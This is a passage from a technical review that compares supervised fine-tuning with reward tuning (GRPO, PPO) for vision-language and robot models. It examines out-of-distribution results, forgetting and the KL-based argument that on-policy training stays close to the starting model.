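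For Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters, SFT raised accuracy on RefCOCO slightly, from 88.1% to 88.8%, but lowered it on LISA from 56.8% to 42.1%. GRPO raised both, to 90.2% and 65.9%. The two tuned models are 1.4 points apart on RefCOCO and almost 24 apart on LISA, where the standard deviation over the GRPO runs was 1.1. The difference in ID accuracy can't plausibly explain the LISA gap. The SFT model's decline on LISA is also more forgetting than overfitting, since it still improved slightly on new ID photographs.

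The reasoning text is a serious rival explanation, however, because the GRPO model wrote out its reasoning before giving its box, while Li and colleagues trained and tested the SFT model with the base model's standard template. LISA's questions require inference, so a model that works through them has an obvious advantage. On RefGTA, where the pictures change but the questions need less inference, GRPO's gain over the starting model nearly disappears. Accuracy was 72.5% for the starting model, 69.8% after SFT and 73.9% after GRPO, with a standard deviation of 1.0 over the GRPO runs.

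Results for the other models, two versions of InternVL3, are harder to interpret. The larger one, with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.8% on LISA before tuning because it didn't follow the answer format, so its 78.8% after GRPO is a poor measure of how much better it became at finding objects. SFT reached 58.4% on LISA but lowered accuracy on RefCOCO, the training data, from 93.0% to 88.3%, which again raises doubts about the SFT settings. GRPO lowered RefCOCO accuracy only to 91.7%.

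OOD accuracy after GRPO also depended heavily on settings that hardly affected ID accuracy. At a sampling temperature of 1.0, the larger InternVL3 scored 48.8% on RefGTA after GRPO and 33.1% after SFT. At a temperature of 1.2, the GRPO score fell to 29.8%, below that of SFT, while accuracy on RefCOCO rose slightly. The training data mattered even more. When Li and colleagues trained the same model on RefGTA instead, using their own variant of GRPO, its accuracy on RefCOCO fell from 93.0% to 27.9%. They attribute this to the narrow range of scenes in RefGTA.

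Li and colleagues also found that after GRPO the model still spreads its probability over many possible coordinates. They attribute this partly to the reward, because dozens of slightly different boxes earn almost the same IoU. This fits the earlier argument that such a reward doesn't force the model to favour one exact bin. But it is unclear whether the spread makes the model more robust. When they adjusted the training to reduce the spread, LISA accuracy rose by 8 points in the smaller InternVL3 and fell by 0.7 points in Qwen2.5-VL.

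In *Boosting the Generalization and Reasoning of Vision Language Models*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison and found much larger gains. They tuned the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on 3,000 RefCOCO images, with a reward of 1 when the average IoU exceeded 0.5 and a bonus for correct formatting. On RefGTA, the starting model scored 22.3%, the SFT model 52.3% and the reward-tuned model 64.2%.

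Li and colleagues measured 72.5% on RefGTA for the same starting model. Deng and colleagues also report inconsistent RefCOCO accuracies for it, 61.8% in one table and 31.8% in others. Differences in prompts, answer formats or test samples probably explain the discrepancies. If so, much of the 42-point gain on RefGTA may just come from the model learning how to answer. In Li and colleagues' experiment, GRPO gained 1.5 points.

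Reward tuning's lead over SFT on RefGTA also means less given the in-distribution scores. It led by 12 points on RefGTA and by 13 on RefCOCO, the in-distribution dataset, so it was simply better at the task on both. Deng and colleagues also used a learning rate 20 times higher for reward tuning than for SFT. The best rate may differ between the two methods, but they describe no search for either.

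Reward tuning had a more distinctive advantage in their classification experiment. They trained on 3,000 images from RefCOCO and a related collection, then tested on Pascal VOC, a different set of photographs. Reward tuning raised accuracy on Pascal VOC from 79.3% to 94.7%, while SFT lowered it to 77.2%. That 17.5-point lead over SFT compares with 12.7 points on in-distribution images.

### GRPO for a model that doesn't write answers

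*GRPO-RM* (Xu, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) adapted GRPO to DINOv2, a model that turns an image into a list of numbers, called a representation, for other programs to use. DINOv2 produces no text, so there are no written answers to sample and score. The researchers instead added a small network that converts the representation into a probability for each class, and treated the full list of classes as the group of answers.

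For an image from one of c classes, the reward of class i is

r_i = c · 1[i is the correct class] − p_i,

where p_i is the probability the model gives to class i, and the bracketed term is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The second part of the reward discourages the model from putting too much probability on any one class. GRPO's usual normalisation then turns the rewards into advantages. With 100 classes, the correct class has an advantage of about 10 and each wrong class about −0.1, almost regardless of what the model predicts.

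This makes the method closer to supervised training than its name suggests. The model doesn't sample anything, and training raises the probability of the correct class whether or not the model would have chosen it. Because the group always contains one right answer and many wrong ones, GRPO never skips an image for being too hard. So two of the proposed reasons for reward tuning's robustness can't apply here, namely that it trains on the model's own answers and that it filters out hard examples.

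On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Xu and colleagues report average accuracies over five runs of 74.41% for GRPO-RM and 68.87% for standard fine-tuning. The standard deviations are large, at 2.28 and 2.70 points, but the difference between the averages is about 3.5 standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. On STL-10, which has ten classes, the difference of 3 points is well within the variation between runs.

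The baseline is a bigger concern, because the untuned DINOv2 scored 74% on ImageNet's 1,000 classes but only 47% on CIFAR-10's ten, which suggests that something in the set-up hurt its performance on small photographs. The extra reward term also contributes much of the benefit on some datasets. On STL-10, GRPO-RM scored 46.4% with the term and 34.9% without it, while standard fine-tuning scored 43.4%. Supervised training can include a similar term that discourages overconfidence.

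Xu and colleagues describe every dataset except ImageNet as out-of-distribution. But they appear to have tuned and tested the model on each dataset separately, which is not an out-of-distribution test in the sense used here. Their results show how well the model learns a new dataset, but not how well it performs when the images change after tuning.

### The results side by side

Each set of three numbers gives the starting, SFT and reward-tuned scores, in that order. Scores are percentage accuracies unless the first column names another measure. The "SFT tuned?" column refers to a search for good SFT settings.

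| Experiment | ID scores | OOD scores | Reward tuning beat start? | SFT tuned? | Both wrote reasoning? | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2B: similar classes, one image each | 56.0 / 51.7 / 80.3 | No test | Yes, ID | No search reported | No | No repeats reported |
| Liu and colleagues, 2B: new COCO categories (mAP) | 6.0 / 7.8 / 20.6 | 9.8 / 13.6 / 31.3 | Yes | No search reported | No | No repeats reported |
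| Liu and colleagues, 7B: new COCO categories (mAP) | 17.5 / 17.5 / 25.4 | 26.3 / 25.7 / 35.8 | Yes | No search reported | No | No repeats reported |
| Liu and colleagues, 2B: LISA (average IoU) | 26.9 / 28.3 / 37.6 | No test | Yes, ID | No search reported | No | No repeats reported |
| Jungo and Fischer, 11B: newer documents | – / 85.6 / 77.5 | – / 94.2 / 96.2 | Unknown | Unclear | No | One score each |
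| Berger and colleagues, 4B: change from SFT after adding GRPO | +23% (CheXpert) | −19% (NIH) | Unclear | Partly: early stopping | Yes | Unclear |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen 3B: RefCOCO to LISA | 88.1 / 88.8 / 90.2 | 56.8 / 42.1 / 65.9 | Yes | No search reported | No | GRPO 4, SFT apparently 1 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen 3B: RefCOCO to RefGTA | 88.1 / 88.8 / 90.2 | 72.5 / 69.8 / 73.9 | Slightly | No search reported | No | GRPO 4, SFT apparently 1 |
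| Deng and colleagues, 3B: RefCOCO to RefGTA | 61.8 / 75.2 / 88.3 | 22.3 / 52.3 / 64.2 | Yes, but start uncertain | No search reported | Unclear | No repeats reported |
| Deng and colleagues, 3B: RefCOCO to Pascal VOC | 39.6 / 50.2 / 62.9 | 79.3 / 77.2 / 94.7 | Yes | No search reported | Unclear | No repeats reported |
| Xu and colleagues, DINOv2: CIFAR-100 | 20.7 / 68.9 / 74.4 | No test | Yes, ID | No search reported | Neither did | 5 each |

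## Evidence from card games, navigation and robot control

In card games, navigation and robot control, researchers can change one thing at a time, such as a rule, a colour or an object's position, which they cannot do in tests on drawings. In the best-known experiments, Chu and colleagues trained models on a card game and a navigation task with either SFT or reward tuning, using equal computation for both methods.

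They first trained the 11-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-Vision with SFT to answer in the required format. From that checkpoint, they continued SFT on one copy and tuned another with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO limits the size of each update as GRPO does, but its baseline is a learned estimate of the expected score, whereas GRPO uses the average score of a group of answers.

### The card game and the streets

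In GeneralPoints, the card game described earlier, the model lists its four cards, then their values, then an equation that equals 24. The navigation task, V-IRL, uses street views of real cities. The model gets four views from its current position and written directions that mention landmarks, then chooses whether to walk forward, turn or stop. Both tasks also have a text version, in which words replace the images.

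A program called a verifier checks each answer. If the answer is wrong, the verifier adds a message to the prompt and the model tries again, up to five times in the card game and twice in navigation. The model earns 5 points for a correct equation and loses between 1 and 3 for a wrong one. In the image versions, it also loses 1.5 points for misreading the cards or missing a landmark.

Chu and colleagues tested two rule changes and two appearance changes. The figures are percentages, and the starting model is the checkpoint from which training with both methods began.

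| What changed in the test | Starting model | After more SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Names of directions, text (correct steps) | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Names of directions, images (correct steps) | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card colour, images | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City, images | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

In all six tests, PPO improved the starting model and SFT made it worse. This is stronger evidence for reward tuning than the result with ImageNet renditions, where GRPO also made the model worse, but less so than SFT.

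### Changed rules

When the rules changed, most of the gap between the methods came from SFT's decline. In the card game with images, PPO gained 3 points and SFT lost 5.6. In the text version of the navigation task, PPO gained 11 points and SFT lost 79.5.

Every hand in the test with changed card values contains at least one jack, queen or king. A model that still counts them as 10 will always fail, so each success shows that the model used a new value. But the model trained with PPO solved only about one hand in seven, with up to five attempts at each. If it had learned to take card values from the instructions, it should have done much better, even allowing for the harder arithmetic.

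The test prompt may have contributed to the errors. In Chu and colleagues' printed example for the new rule, the task description gives the new values, but a later line about the answer format still gives all three cards a value of 10. This may be only a typo in the paper, but if the real prompts contained it too, a model that used 10 was following part of its instructions.

The collapse in navigation is good evidence that SFT made the model's answers rigid, but weaker evidence that the model had no usable spatial skill left. During training, the model turned by naming a compass direction, such as "north". In the test, it had to choose from "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right". In one printed failure, an overfitted model is told to turn right and face northwest, and answers "northwest", which is no longer an allowed action. The printed routes all begin with a turn, and repeated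 failure ends the attempt. A model that kept answering with compass directions could therefore score close to zero without reaching the steps where it only has to walk forward.

PPO's 45% per-step accuracy in the image version is also of limited use, because a model has to get every step right to finish a route. Neither method completed more than 1% of routes under the changed directions.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* attributes SFT's failures under changed rules to training on a single fixed prompt, and reports that varying the prompts helps reduce those failures.

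### Several attempts and a verifier

PPO's advantage also depended on the verifier. In the text version of the card game, Chu and colleagues trained models with different maximum numbers of attempts while keeping total computation the same. Under the changed rule, the gain from PPO was:

| Maximum attempts | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2.15 |
| 5 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 5.99 |

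Reward tuning barely helped when the model had only one attempt, so part of what the model learns must be how to recover from a failed attempt. That skill is useful, but it is different from applying a new rule correctly the first time.

The test format puts SFT at a disadvantage because its training examples contained only a prompt and a perfect answer, while a second attempt in the test comes with the model's earlier mistake and the verifier's message in the prompt. Chu and colleagues anticipated this objection and ran SFT on examples that included errors and verifier messages. Performance under the changed rule still declined, and they conclude that memorisation comes from SFT itself, not from the data.

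That conclusion is too strong, because the control used only text cards and tested one way of making the data more varied. In Hou and colleagues' text-only experiments, changing the source and quantity of the supervised fine-tuning data was enough to remove reinforcement learning's advantage.

### Where reward tuning starts

Reward tuning also needs a suitable starting point. When Chu and colleagues applied PPO directly to the original Llama model on text cards, every run failed. The model wrote long, unstructured answers that the verifier could not reward, including a Python program to search for the solution. PPO also failed when it started from a checkpoint with too much SFT. That checkpoint got fewer than 1% of steps right under the changed directions, and PPO could not restore the lost ability.

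Jin and colleagues studied the range between these extremes with the same Llama model and text cards. The early OOD peak came at SFT step 140. When PPO started from a checkpoint between steps 420 and 1,200, it recovered some of the OOD performance lost since the peak but generally did not exceed the peak. These checkpoints solved roughly 40% to 80% of hands under the training rule. Jin and colleagues argue that PPO needs this mixture of successes and failures because it learns little when almost every answer gets the same score.

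They also reproduced Chu and colleagues' main result, in which PPO beats the final SFT checkpoint. But on each of their three tasks, they found an earlier SFT checkpoint that did better than the reward-tuned model. This suggests that reward tuning mostly repairs damage from excessive SFT. In reward tuning's favour, the best SFT checkpoint is hard to find, because a developer who has no examples of the changed task cannot tell when to stop training.

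### Red cards and new cities

The visual results are the most impressive in the table. These tests changed the images but kept the rules the same. For the card test, Chu and colleagues trained on black suits and tested on red ones. For navigation, they trained on routes in New York and tested on a benchmark that covers nine cities.

SFT failed to learn the image version of the card game even in distribution. Chu and colleagues tried several learning rates and froze different parts of the model, but SFT's success rate never exceeded 30% in these runs. A model that can't play the game it trained on has not overfitted in any ordinary sense, so its poor score on red cards is weak evidence that it memorised the black ones.

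Part of the problem was reading the cards. As training continued, PPO improved the model's accuracy at naming the four cards, and SFT reduced it. Chu and colleagues suggest that SFT trained card reading too little because its target answers contain many more tokens of reasoning than tokens that name cards. They describe PPO's improvement as a by-product of better generalisation. However, their reward penalised misreading, so PPO trained this skill directly. SFT with extra weight on the tokens that name cards would be a fairer comparison. Better card reading also doesn't necessarily mean that the vision encoder improved, since reward tuning changed the encoder very little in probes of other VLMs.

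The navigation test used 18 routes. Two were in New York, though neither was used in training. The percentages correspond to 3 completed routes for the starting model, 2 after more SFT and 14 after PPO, so SFT's decline is a single route. PPO's gain of 11 routes is too large to be explained by luck in the choice of routes, but the test was very small.

It is also unclear how much of this gain involves vision. In the printed example of the image version, text next to the street views indicates when the model has reached an intersection. The directions are to walk to the next intersection and then turn to face north. A model could make that turn without recognising any buildings, although it would need the images to know where to stop. The second attempt also helps. If the main uncertainty is whether to walk on or turn, a message that the first choice was wrong nearly reveals the answer. The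 SFT model had never trained on such messages.

Chu and colleagues point out that 77.8% is well above the previous best result on this benchmark, 44.0%. The difference doesn't cleanly measure what reward tuning adds, because they simplified the task for training by limiting the length of straight roads, and their model could use the verifier.

### Robots: three kinds of change

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM that outputs robot movements instead of text. The RL4VLA study mentioned earlier, *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), compared SFT with reward tuning on OpenVLA, an open VLA. At each step, the model receives one camera image and an instruction such as "put banana on plate", and produces tokens that a program converts into movements of a simulated arm.

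They gave the model a short warm-up on demonstrations, then trained it with PPO, which worked better than GRPO in their tests. The training scenes already varied, with 16 tables, 16 objects and different starting positions. They then tested three kinds of change:

- **Vision:** a new table, moving textures laid over parts of the scene, or noise over the whole image.
- **Semantics:** new objects, new containers or surfaces to put them on, new wordings of the instruction, or extra objects that the robot should ignore.
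- **Execution:** new positions for the objects or the arm, or an object that moves while the robot is reaching for it.

Liu, Gao and colleagues found that, compared with SFT, reward tuning did substantially better on execution, moderately better on semantics, and about as well on vision. On a test with both new objects and new tables, they report that it did 42.6% better than SFT.

In *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026), Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov repeated the training. The table gives the success rates they measured for each kind of change, in per cent. A training step here is one movement of the simulated robot.

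| | Training conditions (ID) | Vision | Semantics | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 82 | 74 | 60 | 46 |
| PPO, 1 million steps | 75 | 65 | 62 | 67 |
| PPO, 2 million steps | 92 | 76 | 75 | 82 |
| PPO from the SFT model, 1 million steps | 87 | 78 | 69 | 51 |

After the full 2 million steps, PPO leads SFT by 36 points on execution, 15 on semantics and 2 on vision. It also leads by 10 points under the training conditions, so some of these leads may only show that PPO is better at the task.

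The halfway results help to separate robustness from better general mastery. After 1 million steps, PPO was 7 points behind SFT under the training conditions but 21 points ahead on execution, a lead that better general mastery can't explain. On semantics it was 2 points ahead, which suggests at most a small advantage in robustness. On vision it was 9 points behind.

At the end of training, PPO's success rate was 16 points lower under visual changes than under the training conditions, while SFT's was 8 points lower. By this measure, the reward-tuned robot was less robust to changes in appearance than the supervised one.

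### How well the robot results hold

The reproduction supports the original ranking of the three kinds of change but shows that the original SFT baseline was too weak. Liu, Gao and colleagues used 16,000 demonstrations and 60,000 training steps. Poyarkov and colleagues used only 2,000 demonstrations and stopped after 7,500 steps, but their model's average success across all the changed conditions was 62%, compared with about 55% in the original study. PPO results were similar in both studies, so the gap between the methods shrank from about 20 points to 15. As in the card game, some of the apparent benefit of reward tuning came from comparing it with SFT that had gone on too long.

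The reproduction is not fully independent because it uses the original simulator, code and settings for PPO. Most results come from two training runs, and some from only one. The execution gap is large enough to be convincing despite these limitations, but the 2-point gap on vision is too small.

The original in-distribution scores are also somewhat uncertain. Liu, Gao and colleagues' project page describes the two methods as comparable in the training setting, while Poyarkov and colleagues quote the 16-point gap given earlier, which fits better with their own results.

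### Why practice helps with execution

In robotics, mistakes tend to compound after SFT on demonstrations, a well-known weakness that Liu, Gao and colleagues give as a reason to try reward tuning. A small mistake takes the arm to a position that no demonstration covers, where the model is more likely to make another mistake and move even further from the demonstrations. Under PPO, the robot acts for itself during training, so it encounters the results of its own mistakes and earns a reward when it recovers.

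Liu, Gao and colleagues considered two explanations for PPO's advantage. The first is that PPO uses more data. They tried SFT with up to 64,000 demonstrations, about 1.26 million movements, but it stopped improving at 16,000. The second is that PPO explores more widely. They found that with PPO the arm covered more of the workspace, and held its gripper at a wider range of angles, than in the SFT data.

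If the second explanation is right, the execution test is less out of distribution for PPO than for SFT. An unusual arm position may be missing from the demonstrations used for SFT but have come up during PPO's 2 million steps of making and correcting mistakes. This is a practical advantage, but it would come from a difference in training data and wouldn't require the model to have learned the task's goal any better.

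The same skill may account for part of reward tuning's lead on semantics, because a robot given a new instruction must still complete the physical task. The Liu, Gao and colleagues project page has example videos for seven semantic changes, including a case for each where SFT fails and reward tuning succeeds. In all seven cases, the page describes the SFT robot as getting stuck, hovering after it has grasped the object or failing to put it down. None of these descriptions mentions a wrong object or destination. In other examples, the reward-tuned robot does misunderstand, putting the wrong object on the plate or the right object in the wrong place. The videos were selected, so they don't show how often each error occurs, and a robot might hover because it doesn't know where to go.

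Reward tuning is less effective after a lot of SFT. When Poyarkov and colleagues started PPO from their SFT model, after 1 million steps it succeeded 87% of the time under the training conditions but only 51% on execution, where ordinary PPO had already reached 67%. A longer run might have narrowed the difference. They suggest that a model that closely fits the demonstrations is harder to change through reward alone, which resembles PPO's failure to rescue the overfitted navigation model.

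Supervised data did no such harm when the researchers used it during PPO. They started again from the warm-up model and added a penalty for disagreeing with the SFT model, then phased out the penalty between steps 100,000 and 300,000. After 1 million steps, success was 93% under the training conditions and 79% on execution, close to what ordinary PPO achieved after twice as many steps. The robot could evidently learn from the SFT model's choices without acquiring its weakness on execution, as long as it also practised.

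Reward tuning doesn't always improve generalisation. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), researchers applied PPO to another robot model, π0.5, and rewarded success on instructions and scenes it had already trained on. Afterwards, the standard model scored within 4 points of its starting score on every test in two groups of altered tasks. The varied scenes in the OpenVLA experiments may therefore have mattered as much as the reward.

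### Why vision is the least settled

Reward tuning has its clearest advantage over SFT when execution changes. Its advantage on new rules and instructions is moderate, and the size depends heavily on how much SFT has damaged the model. The evidence on visual changes conflicts. Reward tuning gained 18 and 61 points over the starting model in Chu and colleagues' tests, but the two methods performed almost equally on robots.

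One reason is that "vision" covers several different problems. With playing cards, a model only has to ignore the colour. A new city has unfamiliar buildings, but the directions keep the same form. Noise and moving textures on a robot's camera image hide information that the model needs, and practice at moving the arm can't restore it. There is no reason to expect one training method to affect all of these problems in the same way.

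The two studies also trained vision differently. Chu and colleagues deducted points when the model misread a card or missed a landmark. The OpenVLA reward depended only on progress with the task, with no separate reward for identifying objects correctly. Reward tuning may improve performance on new images mainly when the reward directly scores visual recognition, or when SFT has failed to teach it.

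The earlier results on ImageNet renditions and Li and colleagues' results on video game scenes fit this more cautious reading. The large visual gains come from a card game that SFT never learned properly and a navigation test with 18 routes. To show that reward tuning itself makes a model more robust to new images, researchers would need an SFT model that performs equally well on the training images, the same number of attempts for both methods, and a much larger set of routes without written hints.

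## Regularisation: staying close to the starting model

In many of the comparisons so far, SFT left the model worse than it started on unfamiliar inputs, while reward tuning did less harm or none. One possible reason is regularisation, which here means anything in training that limits how far the model moves from its starting point. *RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld and colleagues, gives the most exact version of this idea. A new task usually has many solutions that score equally well. The paper argues that training on the model's own samples tends to find a solution close to the starting model in KL divergence, whereas SFT moves the model towards the target outputs, however far away those are. Staying closer to the starting model should then reduce forgetting.

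### The argument step by step

For two distributions q and p over possible answers y, the KL divergence is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_y q(y) ln( q(y) / p(y) ).

The KL divergence between two distributions, q and p, is zero when they are identical, and its unit is the nat when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Swapping q and p generally changes the result.

Take a single prompt, and suppose each answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Let π_0 be the starting model, S the set of correct answers and π_0(S) their total probability. If we sample from the starting model and throw away the wrong answers, the remaining ones follow the distribution π_0(·|S), which keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. For any distribution q that always gives a correct answer,

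KL(q ‖ π_0) = KL(q ‖ π_0(·|S)) − ln π_0(S).

The last term is the same for every such q, and the first is zero only when q equals π_0(·|S). So the smallest change that makes the model always correct is to drop the wrong answers and keep the correct ones in the same proportions to each other.

When reward tuning scores answers as 0 or 1, the average REINFORCE gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of SFT on the current model's own correct answers. Each update therefore moves the model towards its own distribution filtered to correct answers, and the next samples come from the updated model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeating this leads to the always-correct model with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model, KL(π ‖ π_0).

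Suppose the starting model gives a probability of 0.6 to a wrong answer, 0.3 to correct answer A and 0.1 to correct answer B. Keeping only the correct answers in proportion gives A 0.75 and B 0.25, and the distance from the start is 0.75 ln(0.75/0.3) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.1) = 0.92 nats. Other ways of being always correct are further away:

| Training target | Probability of A | Probability of B | KL from the start (nats) |
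|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in proportion | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| A and B equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.06 |
| A alone | 1 | 0 | 1.20 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |

SFT on examples that all use B has the last row as its target. But SFT on a three-to-one mixture of A and B has the same target as the first row. SFT's disadvantage in this example comes from its labels, because whoever wrote them could not know which correct answer the model already preferred.

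### What the proof assumes

The theorem covers only scores of 0 and 1, so it doesn't directly apply to graded rewards such as IoU. It also assumes that the distributions the model can produce share a particular mathematical form (an exponential family) and that one of them is always correct. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally have this form.

The theorem also assumes that each round of training brings the model almost all the way to its filtered version before it samples again. In practice, training takes a small step and then resamples, and this changes the result even in the example above. If the model has a separate adjustable score for each of the three answers and follows the exact gradient in tiny steps, then by the time it is correct 99% of the time, A has a probability of about 0.95 and B about 0.04. The solution nearest the starting model with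 the same success rate would give them 0.74 and 0.25. The gap is wider after training because the score of the more likely correct answer rises more at every step. The trained model ends up 1.02 nats from the starting model, against a minimum of 0.86. That is still much closer than a model that gives B 99%, which is 2.23 nats away, so I would treat the theorem as describing a tendency, not a guarantee.

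The argument has a more basic limit for classification. If only one output string is correct, as when a model answers with a bare class name, the filtered distribution puts all its probability on that string, which is also the SFT target. The argument then gives no reason to expect reward tuning to end up closer to the starting model. The model may still change differently during training, because the two methods weight the examples differently.

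If the model writes out its reasoning first, it again has more than one acceptable output, because many different texts can lead to the same class name. Reward tuning can then keep the model's own phrasing, while SFT on someone else's reasoning replaces it. Tasks that output robot movements or bounding boxes also allow more than one acceptable answer.

### How well distance predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues first tested the idea on a toy problem called ParityMNIST, in which a network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 4, the correct answers are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. They trained a small three-layer network on 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. SFT used one arbitrary labelling, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, while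 in reward tuning any digit of the right parity earned the reward.

A single curve related forgetting to KL(start ‖ tuned) for networks from every method, across about 500 results per method, including checkpoints from partway through training. The curve's R², the share of the variation in forgetting it explains, was 0.96, compared with 0.34 to 0.58 for measures of how much the network's weights had changed. The 0.96 applies only to this toy network, and the same kind of fit gave 0.71 for language models with 3 billion parameters.

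In a more direct test on the toy problem, the researchers calculated the correct labelling nearest to the starting network for each image and used it for SFT. This version of SFT forgot less than reward tuning. In another test, SFT on the outputs of a reward-tuned network matched reward tuning on both the new task and the old one. Both results are good evidence that the benefit comes from where the network ends up and does not require a reward, at least at this tiny scale.

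The theorem is about minimising KL(tuned ‖ start), but in the experiments the best predictor of forgetting is KL(start ‖ tuned). This difference probably matters little. KL(tuned ‖ start) predicted forgetting nearly as well on the toy problem, with an R² of 0.93, and in the example with answers A and B, both measures are lowest at the same three-to-one split for any fixed success rate.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker relationship in text-only models. They trained Llama and Qwen models to follow instructions, answer knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles, then tested each model on the tasks it had not been trained on. Across 18 results from two small models, the correlation between KL(start ‖ tuned) and forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit accounts for only 27% of the variation in forgetting.

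The two studies' figures are not directly comparable, because Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve, while Chen and colleagues calculated a linear correlation over three tasks whose KL values ranged from 0.4 to over 1,200. But the individual results show that distance from the starting model doesn't determine forgetting on its own. Training a Llama model on the arithmetic puzzles with GRPO produced a KL of 70.6 without lowering its scores on other tasks. A Qwen model trained on its own correct answers to the knowledge questions had a KL of only 3.0, yet lost 14 points on other tasks.

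One reason may be where researchers measure the distance. Both groups measured it on the new task, whereas forgetting happens on other tasks. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a bound for the old task itself:

change in old-task score ≤ B √(H·D/2).

Here B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and D is the average KL per token between the old and new models on the old task's inputs. If scores run from 0 to 1 and answers have up to 100 tokens, a D of 0.0002 limits the loss to 10 percentage points. At a D of 0.02 the limit is 100 points, the most a score could fall anyway. KL measured on the new task gives no similar guarantee unless that task's inputs resemble the old ones. For example, a VLM could change little on photographs of cars but a great deal on scanned documents.

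### Whether on-policy data causes the closeness

Reward tuning could stay close to the starting model because it trains on the current model's own outputs (on-policy data) or because it lowers the probability of bad answers. To separate these two features, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a language model on science questions with four methods. GRPO has both features and SFT has neither. The third method sampled from the current model but learned only from correct answers, and the fourth used correct and incorrect answers from other sources. The third behaved like GRPO and the fourth like SFT, so the closeness appears to come from on-policy data.

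Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different experiment. When they replaced GRPO with plain REINFORCE, the models learned less but still forgot little. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 60.4 points on the arithmetic puzzles with GRPO, 7.5 with REINFORCE and 25.5 with SFT. On other tasks, it improved slightly with both kinds of reward tuning and lost 36.4 points with SFT.

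A result from robot control supports this. *VLA-OPD* (2026) tested on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model supervises the robot's own attempts. This method preserved skills on unseen tasks about as well as reward tuning did, while SFT on recorded demonstrations lost most of them. If this holds more widely, something other than the reward score protects old abilities.

The projection argument does not fully explain why the samples have to be fresh. SFT on correct answers sampled once from the starting model has exactly the target that is nearest according to the theorem, but Chen and colleagues found that it caused heavy forgetting. In one case, it moved the model almost ten times as far from its starting point as GRPO did. Training on a finite set of examples can evidently move a model well past the distribution they came from, especially when the examples are repeated.

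Chen and colleagues offer a different intuition, using a simulation with bell curves. One peak of the target represents old knowledge and another represents the new task. If the model has only one peak, that peak has to move from the old task to the new one, and reward tuning causes slightly more forgetting than SFT. If the model has two, reward tuning can move one and leave the other in place, while SFT takes some probability away from the old peak. They think large language models are more like the second case. But when they put the new task further from the model's starting peaks, reward tuning caused forgetting too.

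On-policy data alone may not be enough to prevent forgetting either. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), a study of robot models that learn tasks one after another, found that a large pretrained model and LoRA were also needed. LoRA is a technique that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

### SFT's forgetting depends on its settings

If distance from the starting model is what matters, gentler SFT should cause less forgetting. The clearest VLM evidence comes from *On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, varying the learning rate and length of training for both SFT and GRPO. GRPO caused very little forgetting at any of these settings. Forgetting under SFT depended strongly on the settings, and high learning rates improved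 accuracy on the CIFAR photographs but caused catastrophic losses in other domains.

If a study finds that SFT forgets after testing only one SFT learning rate, the forgetting may be due more to that learning rate than to SFT itself. Most of the vision studies discussed earlier report no search for a good rate. The CIFAR result also supports the more modest claim that reward tuning is safer when nobody has found the right settings. But each CIFAR photograph has only one correct class name, so if the model answered with the name alone, the nearest-solution argument can't explain GRPO's advantage. The cause must then lie in how each method gets the model to that answer.

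*Fine-tuning VLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think* reports that a low learning rate or fewer trainable parameters was enough to prevent SFT from causing forgetting on questions about unfamiliar images. Another kind of forgetting remained when the images were familiar but the text was not. A VLM can therefore stay robust to new images while becoming less able to follow new instructions, so both need to be tested.

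Lowering the learning rate may limit how well a model learns the new task. In Chen and colleagues' text-only experiments, SFT on the model's own correct answers caused less forgetting at a lower rate but didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with ten passes through the data. Reward tuning still did better than SFT when Shenfeld and colleagues accounted for this trade-off.

### The explicit penalty is a separate matter

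Shenfeld and colleagues found that reward tuning stays close to the starting model even without GRPO's optional KL penalty. Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with a penalty coefficient of 0.05 and with none, and found a similar balance between learning and forgetting in every case except Llama models trained to follow instructions.

For VLMs, the main evidence comes from continual learning, in which a model trains on several tasks in sequence. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL on seven sets of questions about images. By the end of training, accuracy on each task had fallen from its best by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO lowered average final accuracy only from 60.0% to 59.5%.

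They conclude that the penalty is not the main reason for the low forgetting, which seems right for the seven tasks. However, training without it became unstable on the last three tasks, and they had to restart it several times from earlier checkpoints. The penalty also protected at least one general ability. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image, the model's score when asked to reason first fell from 86.6% to 74.2% without the penalty but rose to 88.5% with it.

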